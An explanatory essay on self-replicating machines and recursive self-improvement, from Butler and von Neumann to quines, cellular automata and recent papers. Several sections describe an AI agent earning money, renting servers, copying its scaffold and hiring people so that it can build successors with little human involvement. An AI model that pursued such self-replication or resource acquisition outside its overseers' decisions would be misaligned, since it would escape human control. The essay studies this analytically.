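# Self-replicating machines and self-directed improvement: could a networked program design and build its own successor?

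## What would a networked computer have to do to build its successor?

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, which can then make further copies. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Engineers have mostly pictured a robot or an automatic factory that digs up raw material, turns it into parts and assembles them. A computer that cannot move could also replicate without a robot, by using existing networks to buy components, rent servers and hire labour. Whoever does the digging, soldering and carrying now would still do it.

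Such a computer might do more than copy itself. If it could design something better and pay people to make it, it would have a successor. A successor is a new program or machine that an earlier one at least partly built, and that takes over the earlier one's work and should do it better. Whether this could happen is partly a question of theory and partly one of engineering, and a surprising amount depends on banks, couriers and landlords.

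### A machine with no hands

Suppose a program runs continuously on a single server with electricity, a network connection and some money in a bank account. The server has no arms or wheels, so the program can change things outside it only by sending messages or payments to others, such as a parts shop, a chip manufacturer or a technician.

The program is an *agent*, software that takes many steps toward a goal using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Most agents now run on a language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text and computer code. The network stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, a very large set of numbers. The *scaffold* is the ordinary code, prompts, memory and tools that turn the model into an agent. An agent can edit its scaffold much as a programmer would. Weights are harder to edit by hand, and the agent may not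 have a copy of them, since many agents use the network to query a model that runs on a company's computers. Such an agent could copy its whole scaffold without copying the weights, which provide most of its ability.

*Replication* means making a working copy of a system that can itself make further copies. *Self-improvement* means a change that a system makes to its own code, weights or hardware that raises its performance by some stated measure. When the improved system carries out the next round of improvement, the process is *recursive self-improvement*. Replication and self-improvement can each happen without the other. A contributor to the Science Forums thread *is a replicator possible now* explained this by saying that a replicator that always follows its plans can only make exact copies, but that it can start to change once it can modify the plans.

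A computer with a payment account can leave the physical work of building its successor to others by hiring industrial machines for a short time. In another thread on the site, *designing a machine that can replicate its self*, one member asked why anybody would spend so much material on giving a device the ability to replicate when it would almost never use that ability. The same member suggested that industry already works like an ant colony, with different machines in different roles.

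### The steps of the loop

To get from one machine to the next, the program has to bring about seven things.

1. **Earn and pay.** Income has to cover rent, power and connection, with something left over for the next machine, and suppliers have to accept the program's money.
2. **Design.** The program writes a *specification*, a statement of what the new design must do, and then produces a design that meets it. This may be as modest as choosing a better combination of existing parts, or as ambitious as a new processor.
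3. **Obtain parts.** It orders them, and copes when the shop is out of stock or sends the wrong ones. A new processor also needs *fabrication*, the physical manufacture of a chip from a finished layout.
4. **Assemble and install.** Somebody opens the boxes, fits the parts together and plugs the machine in.
5. **Transfer the program.** Scaffold, weights, memory and passwords arrive on the new machine intact, and the program starts there.
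6. **Check that the result is better.** Old and new do the same tasks, and the program compares them by a measure that it fixed beforehand.
7. **Repeat.** The new machine takes over the accounts and begins again at the first step.

The program would need to check each new machine. Without that check, the loop would still run, but a fault in one generation would pass to the next, and the machines could get steadily worse while the program kept paying for them. Repetition separates this loop from ordinary purchasing, since plenty of software already orders spare parts.

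### Three achievements that people confuse

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system has "reproduced" or "improved itself". It could mean any of three rather different things.

An agent might replicate itself by copying its program over the network onto a server rented by the hour or month. The copy counts as a successor only if it does the work better than the original, for instance because the rented machine is faster.

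It might instead produce a better program for the computer it already has. Luminal, a Science Forums member, described the simplest form of this and called it "seed AI". The program changes some part of itself, at random or with some guidance from a programmer. If the new version crashes, the program tries another change. If it runs, the program tests it against the old version and keeps whichever performs better. Luminal wondered why, after decades of talk, nobody had built a true seed AI. Much of the difficulty lies in making the changes and testing them. A random change to working code usually breaks it or does nothing useful, and comparing versions requires a test that a program cannot pass by exploiting a loophole.

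Or it might produce better hardware, but this is much slower. According to *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, an essay in favour of free tools for hardware design, a programmer can compile and test code in seconds, while a hardware prototype requires ordering parts, screwing them together and soldering. The essay describes a week as extremely fast for a new mechanical prototype and one to two months as typical in many industries.

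| Step | Copy on a rented server | Better program, same computer | Better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn and pay | Yes, for the rent | Only to keep the present computer running | Yes, for parts, labour and fabrication |
| Design | No | Yes, of code or weights | Yes, of a chip or a whole machine |
| Obtain parts | No, the rental company has them | No | Yes |
| Assemble and install | No, the company has done it | No | Yes |
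| Transfer the program | Yes | The new version replaces the old one | Yes |
| Check the result | That the copy works | That it performs better | That it performs better for its cost |
| Repeat | The copy makes a copy | The new version makes the next change | The new machine designs the next one |

Only the hardware column of the table includes every step. An agent's ability to copy itself to a rented server is therefore no evidence that it could design a processor. A system that lays out excellent processors may also have no way to buy even basic tools.

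A program that replaces its computer every three years with the newest model in the shop falls between replicating itself and designing a successor. Its machines get faster, but only because the manufacturer's engineers improve them. The program is replicating itself onto better hardware, and its machines would stop improving if the engineers stopped work.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of self-reproducing machines has no single originator. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, later the British prime minister, published the novel *Coningsby*, whose narrator looks at industrial Manchester and marvels at "machines making machines". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical chapter on nineteenth-century versions of the idea, identifies at least three writers who explored it at length in the two decades after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

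Samuel Butler was the earliest of them, with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* printed on 13 June 1863. Butler wrote that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors" and observed that people already used machines to make machines. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, because even very advanced machines would at first need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. The letter still ends by recommending that people destroy all machines. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler went further and argued that machines can reproduce as a group with outside help, as flowers do with bees.

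Around 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge discussion society a machine that learns from experience and "might make others like itself". Its descendants would differ slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. Marshall supposed that a powerful enough machine might dig its own coal in places where nobody had heard of any. In George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator fears machines that develop "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which are roughly what the fixed server has to buy.

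In 1891, the American author Wilford Hall seemed to accept that a machine might reproduce, but he denied that an inventor could expect one to evolve inventions more complex than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann refuted this about fifty years later.

In Butler's and Marshall's accounts, machines improve mostly because people breed them, or through accident and selection. A century after Butler, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) argued briefly that a machine could deliberately design better machines itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good expected the process to accelerate. If one grants the definition, the conclusion about design follows,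 but the argument does not explain how the machine would get the money, parts and technician needed to build what it designs.

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the idea of the singularity, the upheaval that machines more intelligent than humans would cause. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds early hints of the idea in Butler, and mentions that Alan Turing discussed similar ideas in 1951, explicitly referring to Butler. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Good concisely stated an idea that others had approached in different ways.

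### The computer that buys a building

The version closest to the fixed server comes from an amateur, in a Science Forums thread called *Self replicating robots of another kind*. The thread opens with the remark that the more complicated a robot is, the more complicated the thing it has to reconstruct. To get around this, the poster proposed putting a computer in a building and letting it earn money online, for example by renting out its processing power. When it had saved enough, it would order another computer and pay the delivery person to install it. If one person couldn't do both, the first would leave the box inside and a second would come the next day to install the computer.

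The installer's job is deliberately simple. They insert two USB sticks, switch the computer on, remove one stick and connect the machine to the network. The new computer starts with the right software, and the removed stick carries a copy for the next installation. The network pays for building maintenance, the internet connection and a cleaner from its online bank account. Once a building is large enough, the network hires an "expander", a person who inspects a second building and sets up a new unit there, with its own bank account and a link to its parent. Old units have a small yearly chance of "death", in which they sell everything and transfer the money to related units.

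The archived thread shows no date, but it probably began in late March 2008. The forum numbers its threads in order, and this one's number is only 221 higher than that of *Arthur C. Clarke Dead at 90*, a thread started on the news of the novelist's death. Physics World's *Arthur C Clarke dies at 90* (2008) reported his death on 19 March 2008. The proposer also planned to look something up at university after Easter, which fell on 23 March that year. The last replies came more than four months later.

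According to the first reply, maintenance would be a problem because the number of staff rises roughly in line with the number of computers. Operators of server farms already had every incentive to do without people, yet none had done so. The proposer answered that the network could stop communicating with a broken computer and leave it in place. Someone later objected that thousands of computers would still have several faults a day that needed attention, which would require a full-time staff.

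Needing a fixed ratio of technicians to computers does not stop growth as long as each computer earns more than it costs to run. Suppose that each computer earns *r* dollars a month and costs *c* in power, space and connection, and that one technician on a monthly wage of *w* looks after *n* computers. Each computer then leaves a monthly surplus of *r* − *c* − *w*/*n*, and it can pay for another computer of price *p* after *p*/(*r* − *c* − *w*/*n*) months. As an invented example, let *r* = 60, *c* = 40, *w* = 4,000 and *p* = 600. With 400 computers per technician, the surplus is $10 a month, so a computer takes five years to pay for another and is probably obsolete by then. With 200 computers per technician, the surplus is zero and it can never pay for another.

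Cheaper computers help only up to a point. The historian George Dyson, in Make's *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, noted that memory costing about $100,000 in 1947 had fallen to one-hundredth of a cent, while the cost of people relative to machines kept rising. The building would also have to compete for processing customers with professional data centres, where each technician looks after far more machines.

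The proposer had wondered whether a government might seize a building that couldn't clearly be traced to a human owner. The legal objection was that property ownership is a matter of public record and that computers cannot own buildings. The proposer conceded that someone would have to own the buildings on behalf of every unit. Another member asked how such a system could become independent of its makers, who would regard it as theirs. The proposer said they would have to disown it, and later added that losing track of one building would have the same effect. The second claim seems hasty, since a forgotten building still has a registered owner.

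Renting servers avoids much of this. One of the late replies compared the scheme to Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out servers. A tenant doesn't need a building or a repair crew, but it still needs an account that the company will accept.

The proposal covers most of the loop but leaves out design, and therefore the check for improvement. When someone suggested that the AI could employ people until it had developed robots to replace them, the proposer replied that the system was never meant to have any real intelligence. A person would also have had to keep its supplier list and email templates up to date.

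### What would count as success

A networked computer should count as building its successor even if people do some of the labour, just as a computer company makes computers without mining its own copper. People may do for the server whatever they would do for any paying customer, such as delivering a box, tightening a screw or manufacturing a chip from a finished layout. But the program must make the decisions. If a person writes the specification, produces the design, judges whether the result is good enough or adds money to the account when income falls short, that person has carried out a step of the loop. The first machine is an exception, because people must build it and give it some starting money.

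By this rule, relying on the installer with the USB sticks is acceptable, but relying on the person who updates the supplier list is not. One could test this by having the founders leave for a few years. The network could hire other installers, but the supplier list would go out of date and the orders would eventually fail.

The three achievements also have different tests of success. A copy on a rented server succeeds if it runs without the original, pays its own rent and can copy itself. A better program has to beat the old one on tasks that neither version has practised on. Better hardware has to do the same work faster or more cheaply, even after including the cost of designing and building it. Recursive self-improvement takes at least two rounds to demonstrate, because the first shows only that a machine can build something better than itself, and a second is needed to show that the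 new machine can do the same.

Human help is a matter of degree, so it is worth recording how many hours of paid work each generation took and what people did in that time. The number of hours can mislead, because someone who approves each payment with a click adds only a few seconds of labour to a generation, yet the whole loop can stop when that person is away.

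## How can a machine make a copy of itself, or something more complex?

The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course introduces self-reproduction with a puzzle. A car factory is more complicated than a car, because it needs the instructions for the car as well as the robots and tools that follow them. By the same reasoning, a factory that makes factories would have to be more complicated than itself. Wilford Hall doubted in 1891 that machines could evolve inventions more complex than themselves, based on much the same intuition.

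Von Neumann stated the objection more carefully in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the text of a 1948 lecture. A machine that can build another must contain a complete description of it, as well as the mechanisms that read the description and do the work. So each generation ought to be a little simpler than the one before. Yet organisms reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods some of their descendants have evolved to be far more complex.

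A second difficulty concerns the *description*, the stored instructions for building a machine. If a machine carries its own description, the description is one of its parts and has to describe itself too. In Scientific American (2001), Moshe Sipper and James Reggia compared this to asking an architect for a perfect blueprint of the architect's own studio. The blueprint is in the studio, so it would have to show a small blueprint, which would have to show a smaller one, and so on forever. If the architect leaves the blueprint out, the builders will put up a studio with a blank space where it should be.

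### Using the description twice

In this analogy, von Neumann's solution was to accept the blank space and put a photocopier in the studio. The blueprint shows how to build everything in the studio, including the photocopier, except the blueprint itself. When the new studio is ready, someone photocopies the blueprint and hangs the copy in the gap.

The machine version takes place in a reservoir where elementary parts float about in unlimited numbers. Von Neumann thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, though he worried that the wrong choice of parts could make the problem trivial. The machine has three working components and a description:

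- A is a *universal constructor*, a machine that can build any machine of a given class from a description and a supply of parts.
- B copies any description it receives, as a tape punch might read one punched tape and produce an identical one.
- C is a controller that switches A and B on in the right order and then releases the product.
- I(X) is the description of some machine X, itself made of the same elementary parts.

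Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, writes out the whole cycle in symbols. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. The machine starts with a description: A + B + C + I(X).
2. A follows the description and builds X: A + B + C + I(X) + X.
3. B copies the description without interpreting it: A + B + C + I(X) + I(X) + X.
4. C puts one copy into X and separates the two machines: [A + B + C + I(X)] + [X + I(X)].

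Now let X be the machine A + B + C, and call that machine D. The cycle becomes

D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)].

The process starts with one machine and one description and ends with two of each. It avoids a regress because I(D) describes only D, not D together with its description. Von Neumann pointed out that D can exist before anyone writes I(D), and that adding the description doesn't change D, so the two can be made in order.

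Both uses of the description are necessary. Without B, the machine would build a complete offspring that could not reproduce, because it would have no description to work from. If the machine had B but not A, it would only produce more tapes. The order of the two steps does not affect the result, since neither changes the description. In the 1948 lecture, A builds before B copies, whereas in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), B copies first.

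Von Neumann's machine copies itself from a description instead of inspecting its own body, because a working machine reacts and changes while something examines it, but a description can stay the same. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) takes up this explanation.

The original objection was partly right, because the complexity of the offspring has to come from somewhere. A fixed constructor can build things much larger than itself, but only if somebody supplies a correspondingly larger description. The mistake was to assume that the complexity has to be in the constructor, or that some of it must be lost along the way.

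A must also be able to build A, B and C, which Sayama calls "by no means trivial". Freitas and Merkle quote a similar warning from Barry McMullin, who noted that a constructor is universal only for a particular set of machines, and may not belong to that set. For example, a joiner's workshop may be able to make every possible piece of wooden furniture, but it can't make another workshop, because the saws are steel. McMullin added that replication requires much less than universality, since the machine only has to be able to build itself.

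Living cells turned out to work in a similar way. Freitas and Merkle match A to the ribosomes, which build proteins; B to the enzyme that copies DNA; C to the molecules that switch genes on and off; and the description to DNA. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before anybody knew the structure of DNA. He expected the analogy to fail at one point, because a natural gene probably contains only general cues rather than a complete description of what it helps to build.

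### From floating parts to a grid

The machine in the reservoir is von Neumann's *kinematic* model, which he never worked out in detail. Describing how an arm finds and grips a floating part would have meant solving many mechanical problems unrelated to the logic. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, he switched to a *cellular automaton*, a grid of squares that are each in one of a few states. At every tick, each square changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. Von Neumann's grid had 29 states. A machine on the grid is a pattern of states, and it builds by changing the states of squares further away.

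Von Neumann died in 1957 and left this design unfinished. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first complete working version in 1995, using 32 states per square, slightly more than in von Neumann's design. The body of their machine occupies 6,329 squares and its description 145,315, about 23 times as many. One replication takes 63 billion ticks, and at the time of publication the designers had not seen it finish. By 2008 a better simulation method could run it in a few minutes on a desktop computer.

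A machine that only replicates itself can be much simpler. Sipper and Reggia describe a loop that Christopher Langton designed in 1984, with only 86 squares and seven kinds of component. Its instructions circulate around the loop. When they reach an arm at the corner, one copy continues around the loop and another goes down the arm, where it directs construction under the rules of the grid. Langton's loop uses its description twice, as von Neumann's machine does, but it can build only more loops.

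### A program that prints itself

The same trick fits into two lines of the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines.

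The gap corresponds to the blank space in the architect's blueprint. In the expression `s % s`, Python interprets the left `s` as instructions and copies the right `s` as data. Programmers call such a program a *quine*. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches a similar program to von Neumann's components piece by piece.

Quines are a special case of a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any mechanical procedure *f* that turns the text of one program into the text of another, Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* turns every text into a program that prints that text, then *e* is a quine. A programmer may therefore write a program as though it could look up its own source code, and there will always be a way to make this work. The lecturer on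 MIT OpenCourseWare stresses that the language and operating system need not provide a way to look up the code, and according to lecture notes from the University of South Carolina, the theorem covers every general-purpose programming language.

The proof avoids the regress because no part of the program has to contain its own text. In notes from the University of Washington, the program has three parts, called here the writer, the assembler and the worker because their original names clash with von Neumann's. The worker does the program's job and needs its full text. The writer only writes down the text of the other two parts. The assembler can reconstruct the writer's text from this output, since the writer is simply the program that produces exactly that output. It then adds the writer's text to the rest and passes everything to the worker.

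As Sayama points out, a quine only prints text and stops, whereas von Neumann's machine builds another working machine, which then starts building too. The printed text does nothing until somebody runs it. To get a running copy, an agent would also need access to a second computer and permission to start programs there, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### How a change gets inherited

The two-line program also shows why the description is the right place to make improvements. Suppose that somebody adds a third line, `x = 7`, to the end of the program and leaves the template alone. The program now prints the old two lines, and the addition is lost after one generation. Suppose instead that the change goes into the template:

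```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nx = 7'
print(s % s)
```

This program has two lines but prints three:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)\nx = 7'
print(s % s)
x = 7
```

The offspring has a line its parent lacked, and when it runs, it prints all three lines again. Every later descendant has the new line too.

The extra line is trivial, but it could be any program at all. In the symbols from before, let F be any additional machine and give D the description I(D + F). Then

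D + I(D + F) → [D + I(D + F)] + [D + F + I(D + F)].

The parent has no F, but its offspring has one and passes it on. Von Neumann observed that an accidental change to the part of the description that covers F turns F into some F′, and the machine can still reproduce. Changes to the part that covers A, B and C usually stop reproduction. A program that edits itself therefore has good reason to experiment with its abilities but be very careful with its copying machinery.

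The program can replace even that machinery if it works in the right order. Zhang and colleagues describe a three-step procedure in which the program stores the new machinery as inactive data, switches control to it, and only then overwrites the old machinery. At every stage, a complete program exists that can still reproduce.

Von Neumann's scheme does not specify what writes the improved description. In his lecture, the changes come from chance, by analogy with mutation. The logic also allows the machine to make them deliberately, and Xie has tried to build a machine that does. Dalek is an agent that carries a text description of its constructor, copier and controller. Xie puts a language model and a compiler in the position of F. The model writes a new capability, and if it passes the compiler's checks, Dalek adds it to the description and later generations inherit it. The construction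 rules stay fixed while one generation builds the next, and any revised rules take effect in the offspring. Xie reports running the system into a third generation.

Dalek relies on its host for program execution, storage and networking, and its agent program queries a remote language model. So Dalek copies essentially just the scaffold. The model's weights stay on another computer, and Dalek will not change them, however many generations it produces.

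### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann had little interest in plain self-copying. Crystals grow by repeating their own pattern, and lecture notes in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* report that he considered this sort of replication trivial. Sipper and Reggia give an even simpler example, a grid in which an empty square fills with a plus sign whenever exactly one of its four neighbours has one. Plus signs soon spread everywhere, but this copying is uninformative. According to the history *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted machines that could also inherit mutations, so that he could obtain automata complex enough to solve real problems.

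Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves, and sometimes more complex ones. He did not give a figure for this threshold or strictly define complexity. His closest attempt at a definition, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, was "the potentiality to do things", by which he meant how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, not how involved the machine looks.

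The answer to this section's question depends on the missing definition. One standard measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that would generate its description. By that measure, a machine working alone, with no random events and no outside information, can gain almost no complexity, because anybody could reconstruct its millionth descendant from the first machine's description and the number 1,000,000. Real growth would have to come from accidents or new data. A networked computer can get new data without much difficulty by downloading data sheets, reading papers and testing what it buys.

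If complexity means what a machine can do, the limit is less strict. Langton's loop shows that even a very simple system can copy itself, so the interesting threshold must be the one for *open-ended* change, where the description can specify a wide range of machines. A universal constructor is one way to reach it, but no one has shown that it is the simplest.

### Offspring that can prove more than their parents

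In 1964 the logician John Myhill gave a precise example of the second kind of growth in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*. He showed that, without mutation or outside help, a machine can produce offspring that proves everything its parent can prove and something more, and that this can continue for endless generations.

The idea is easiest to see with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a machine has some true axioms, strong enough for arithmetic, and prints every theorem that follows from them. Gödel showed that it will never print some true statement of arithmetic, and that there is a mechanical recipe for constructing such a statement from the axioms. The machine can apply the recipe to its own axioms, because its description contains them, and then build an offspring that has the new statement as an additional axiom. The offspring has the same recipe, so it can do the same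 for the next generation.

This refutes the claim that a machine can never build anything more capable than itself, at least if proving theorems counts as a capability. But the new axiom may state only that the parent's axioms never lead to a contradiction, which wouldn't help anyone design a faster processor. The parent could also have simulated its offspring and printed all of the offspring's theorems, though it couldn't have derived them all from its own axioms. If the founder's axioms are false, the recipe no longer guarantees that the added axioms are true.

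The theorem also doesn't help a machine find useful improvements. Myhill's machine finds its next step easily because any unprovable truth will do. A machine that needs a better circuit layout has to search an enormous number of possible changes, most of them bad, and the proof doesn't establish how long the search would take or whether it would succeed.

### Why computing power is not enough

Some systems can run every possible computation, including quines, but cannot contain self-replicating machines. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing such a system.

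Their counterexample is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of squares with heads that move along it, reading and writing. A single head can carry out any computation, given enough time and space. But heads can't cooperate. If two come close together, both halt. Each head also marks every square it leaves with an arrow, and a head that enters squares marked by another halts as well. Information never passes between heads, so no head can set up a second one. The system fails even a lenient test, which requires only some bounded pattern that stays active for at least two ticks and produces any number of copies that behave in the same way.

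A head in this world could still run a program that prints its own text, but the copy would stay on the row and nothing would ever run it.

Cotler and colleagues place replication in a hierarchy of three abilities that a cellular automaton can have. The lowest is *local universality*, the ability to contain a computer that can run any program. Next is the ability to contain self-replicating machines that are also universal computers. The highest is *global universality*, the ability to imitate every other cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension, square by square. An automaton with a higher ability also has the lower ones, but some automata at each lower level lack the next ability. It is still unknown where some famous automata belong. For example, Rule 110, a very simple automaton with only black and white squares, can run any program, but nobody knows whether it can support self-replication.

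The paper also requires the translation between a program and the pattern on the grid to be simple, since an elaborate enough translation could do the computing that is credited to the grid. A similar caution applies to the fixed server of the previous section. A server that can run any program can't necessarily start another server. To do that, it needs a channel through which its output can set other things in motion, and if that channel includes a technician who quietly corrects the orders, the technician deserves some of the credit for the new machine.

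### An introspection threshold for language models

Zhang and colleagues propose a modern counterpart of von Neumann's threshold. They argue that an AI system can sustain recursive self-improvement without human help only if it is capable of *introspection*. They define this, without reference to consciousness, as the system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change.

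The paper uses the recursion theorem to construct an example program that obtains its own source code and simulates itself for at most *T* steps. An evaluator *V* scores the simulated run. A modifier *M* uses the score and the source code to write the next version, which repeats the process. The paper presents the threshold as a conjecture, but it proves several theorems about programs of this form.

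According to one theorem, such a program can eventually turn into any other program. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in the proof the evaluator accepts every change and the modifier works through all possible texts in order of length. The program would therefore turn into an unrelated program or meaningless text as readily as a better version of itself.

A second theorem is meant to show that the introspective structure is necessary. It covers finite systems that receive none of their own code from outside, compute their own edits, and can write any content into any region of their source while leaving the rest unchanged. According to the theorem, any such system must contain a complete description of itself and an interpreter that expands that description.

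The proof depends mainly on these assumptions. In it, the system must make an empty edit, so that the new version is identical to the old one. If the system has to write out each new version in full, it must write out its entire source, and therefore needs access to a full description of itself. A program that edits a file in place doesn't need this description, because it can make an empty edit by doing nothing and can change one line without reading the others.

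The condition about outside code is also a problem, because an ordinary agent can read its scaffold from the disk. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system that gets its code from its environment needs no special structure, but they regard it as dependent on external support. That seems too strict for a machine that may buy its parts and rent its storage, since reading a file takes no decision away from it.

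The theorem also requires *every* region to be open to change. A system that keeps improving its scaffold but never changes its weights falls outside the theorem, as does one that retrains its weights by a fixed method. Either might stall, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must. The paper also excludes random mutation, which it identifies with von Neumann's degenerate case below the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the 1948 lecture, where a machine with a random change in F still reproduces and evolution is the main evidence that complexity can grow.

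So the theorem is about total control over one's own source, a much stronger property than the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it settles anything about existing language models. They base their view that these models fall short on a separate survey of experiments, in which models only partly predict their own behaviour and often fail to find their own mistakes.

### Can a machine foresee what its offspring will do?

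Their third theorem applies more widely. It covers any standard of performance that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs meet and others don't. No procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it meets such a standard. This follows directly from Rice's theorem, a general result about the limits of analysing programs. It may still be possible to prove that one particular change is beneficial, and some designs for self-improving programs require such a proof.

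Sayama finds a related limit in self-replication. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. In Turing's original argument, a machine has to compute its own behaviour from its description. This requires computing the behaviour of a machine that is doing the same thing, and so on without end. Sayama notes that this chain has the same form as D + I(D) producing another D + I(D), if one reads "compute the behaviour of" as "construct". On this interpretation, a line of replicating organisms resembles an attempt to solve the halting problem by building the answer, which continues for as long as the organisms keep replicating.

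Some replicators are predictable despite the match in form. Von Neumann's basic machine, given unlimited parts and no errors, will copy itself forever. Prediction becomes difficult when the descriptions can change, because the offspring may then be any program, and there is no general shortcut for finding out what it will do.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the evaluator judge only the first *T* steps of a run. A networked computer would have to do something similar when it compares a new machine with the old one. It could run both on a few thousand tasks and count the results, but it would have to guess how its successor would handle everything else, including designing the next machine.

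## Does a machine that orders its parts reproduce itself?

Von Neumann's machine takes its parts from a reservoir, but the fixed server would order them from an online shop, and it could even buy its offspring ready-made. An obvious objection is that a computer that buys another computer has made nothing. A manufacturer designed the new machine and a factory assembled it, and if the server had never existed, they would have made the same computer for somebody else. A person who orders a photocopier hasn't built one, and it isn't clear why an order should count for more when a program sends it.

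### The clover and the bumblebee

Butler answered a version of this objection in "The Book of the Machines", the part of *Erewhon* about the evolution of machines. Red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries pollen between flowers, yet nobody says it lacks a reproductive system. Freitas and Merkle quote Butler's conclusion: "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover." By the same reasoning, the people who build machines are part of the machines' reproductive system.

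About a century later, the astronomer Robert Jastrow applied the idea to computers. In the Time essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he described the computer as a new form of life whose human partners would supply electricity and spare parts and "provide for computer reproduction". Freitas and Merkle quote him putting it more bluntly: "We are the reproductive organs of the computer." Jastrow's essay builds on the view of John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College, that people and computers would become two species unable to live without each other.

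Butler was right that outside help doesn't rule out reproduction. But a bumblebee only carries pollen from one clover plant to another, which then makes the seed out of its own material, following its own DNA. A computer factory supplies the new machine's whole body and its design. A virus that infects bacteria is a closer match. It injects its DNA into a cell, and the cell's machinery makes the new viruses, yet biologists still say that the virus replicates. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a 1980 NASA study on self-replicating factories, uses this example to show how much a replicator can leave to its surroundings.

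Jastrow's remark has a different weakness. An organ grows from the body's own description and has no choice about its work, whereas engineers can refuse theirs and, in Jastrow's day, also decided what the next computer would be like. The remark is about computers as a kind, since no particular computer brought about its own successor. In that loose sense chairs also reproduce, because people who like one make another.

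A stricter test is to change the parent and see whether the offspring changes with it. If a mutation gives a clover plant paler flowers, some of its seedlings can inherit the mutation, whichever bee brought the pollen. A change to the server's program will also reach the new computer, because the old server sends it the program. But if a technician fits the old server with a bigger fan, the new one will still arrive with the standard fan, because the manufacturer works from its own drawings.

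So a server that buys finished computers reproduces its program but not its hardware, and the objection is correct about the hardware. If the server sent the factory its own drawings, with the bigger fan in them, later machines would inherit the fan as well, even though the server had assembled nothing itself.

### Parts that are too good

Von Neumann worried that if the parts were complicated enough, the problem of self-reproduction would disappear. *Theoretical Background* describes a long row of industrial robots in which one works and each of the others is complete except for a fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and can do the same for the next. The number of working robots grows, but somebody else had already done nearly all the work of making them.

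Freitas and Merkle list even simpler cases, such as a row of dominoes, where each falling domino produces another, and a letter in a room full of photocopiers. They also cite Bryant Adams's suggestion that a sheet of paper with a $50 coupon might replicate better than one with dull text, since people would have a reason to copy it. A server that pays for its copies is similar to the coupon, because it also gives people a financial reason to make them.

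Requiring a replicator to start from the smallest possible parts doesn't help either, because humans couldn't reproduce from loose atoms. *Theoretical Background* estimates that specifying a random arrangement of the atoms in a 100-kilogram body would take about 10²⁸ bits, whereas human chromosomes hold about 10¹⁰ bits. People can reproduce with so little information because they live among complex molecules that other organisms have already made.

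The difficulty persists in recent models. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) simulates a set of machines that sort, copy and build, using five types of supplied block. Some blocks are inert, but a "Mover" expands in a fixed direction at a fixed time, and a "Gluer" joins neighbouring blocks within its reach. Lano also assumes that a Mover can push many blocks without ever breaking a structure apart. The simulation shows how the steps of replication fit together, but a Mover is arguably already a machine.

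Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, suggested in 1967 that one should always describe a replicator together with its *Rahmen*, or frame, which is everything outside the replicator that it needs, including raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. According to *More Recent Developments*, a historical chapter on self-replicators, Zuse thought that a replicator's autonomy depended on how complex its frame had to be. He planned to leave the control system in the frame and concentrate on construction. He began building an assembly machine based on this plan but gave up in 1974. The fixed server instead keeps control inside the machine and leaves construction to the frame.

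### Measuring how much a replicator does

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, turns the choice of parts into a number, following earlier work with colleagues:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a supplied part

If the parts differ widely, Chirikjian uses the most complicated one. A bacterium that builds itself from amino acids and similar molecules might have a degree in the millions. Chirikjian guesses that the robots engineers have built so far have degrees in the tens or hundreds. A computer that arrives complete has a degree of 1, because the only supplied part is the whole system.

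Ordering components separately barely changes this. Suppose, hypothetically, that complexity is measured by the number of transistors, and that a computer has 300 billion of them, with 100 billion on its largest chip. If the server orders the chips, board and case and pays a technician to assemble them, the degree rises from 1 to 3, even if the server is credited with all the technician's work. Chirikjian notes that any part containing a microprocessor limits the degree in this way.

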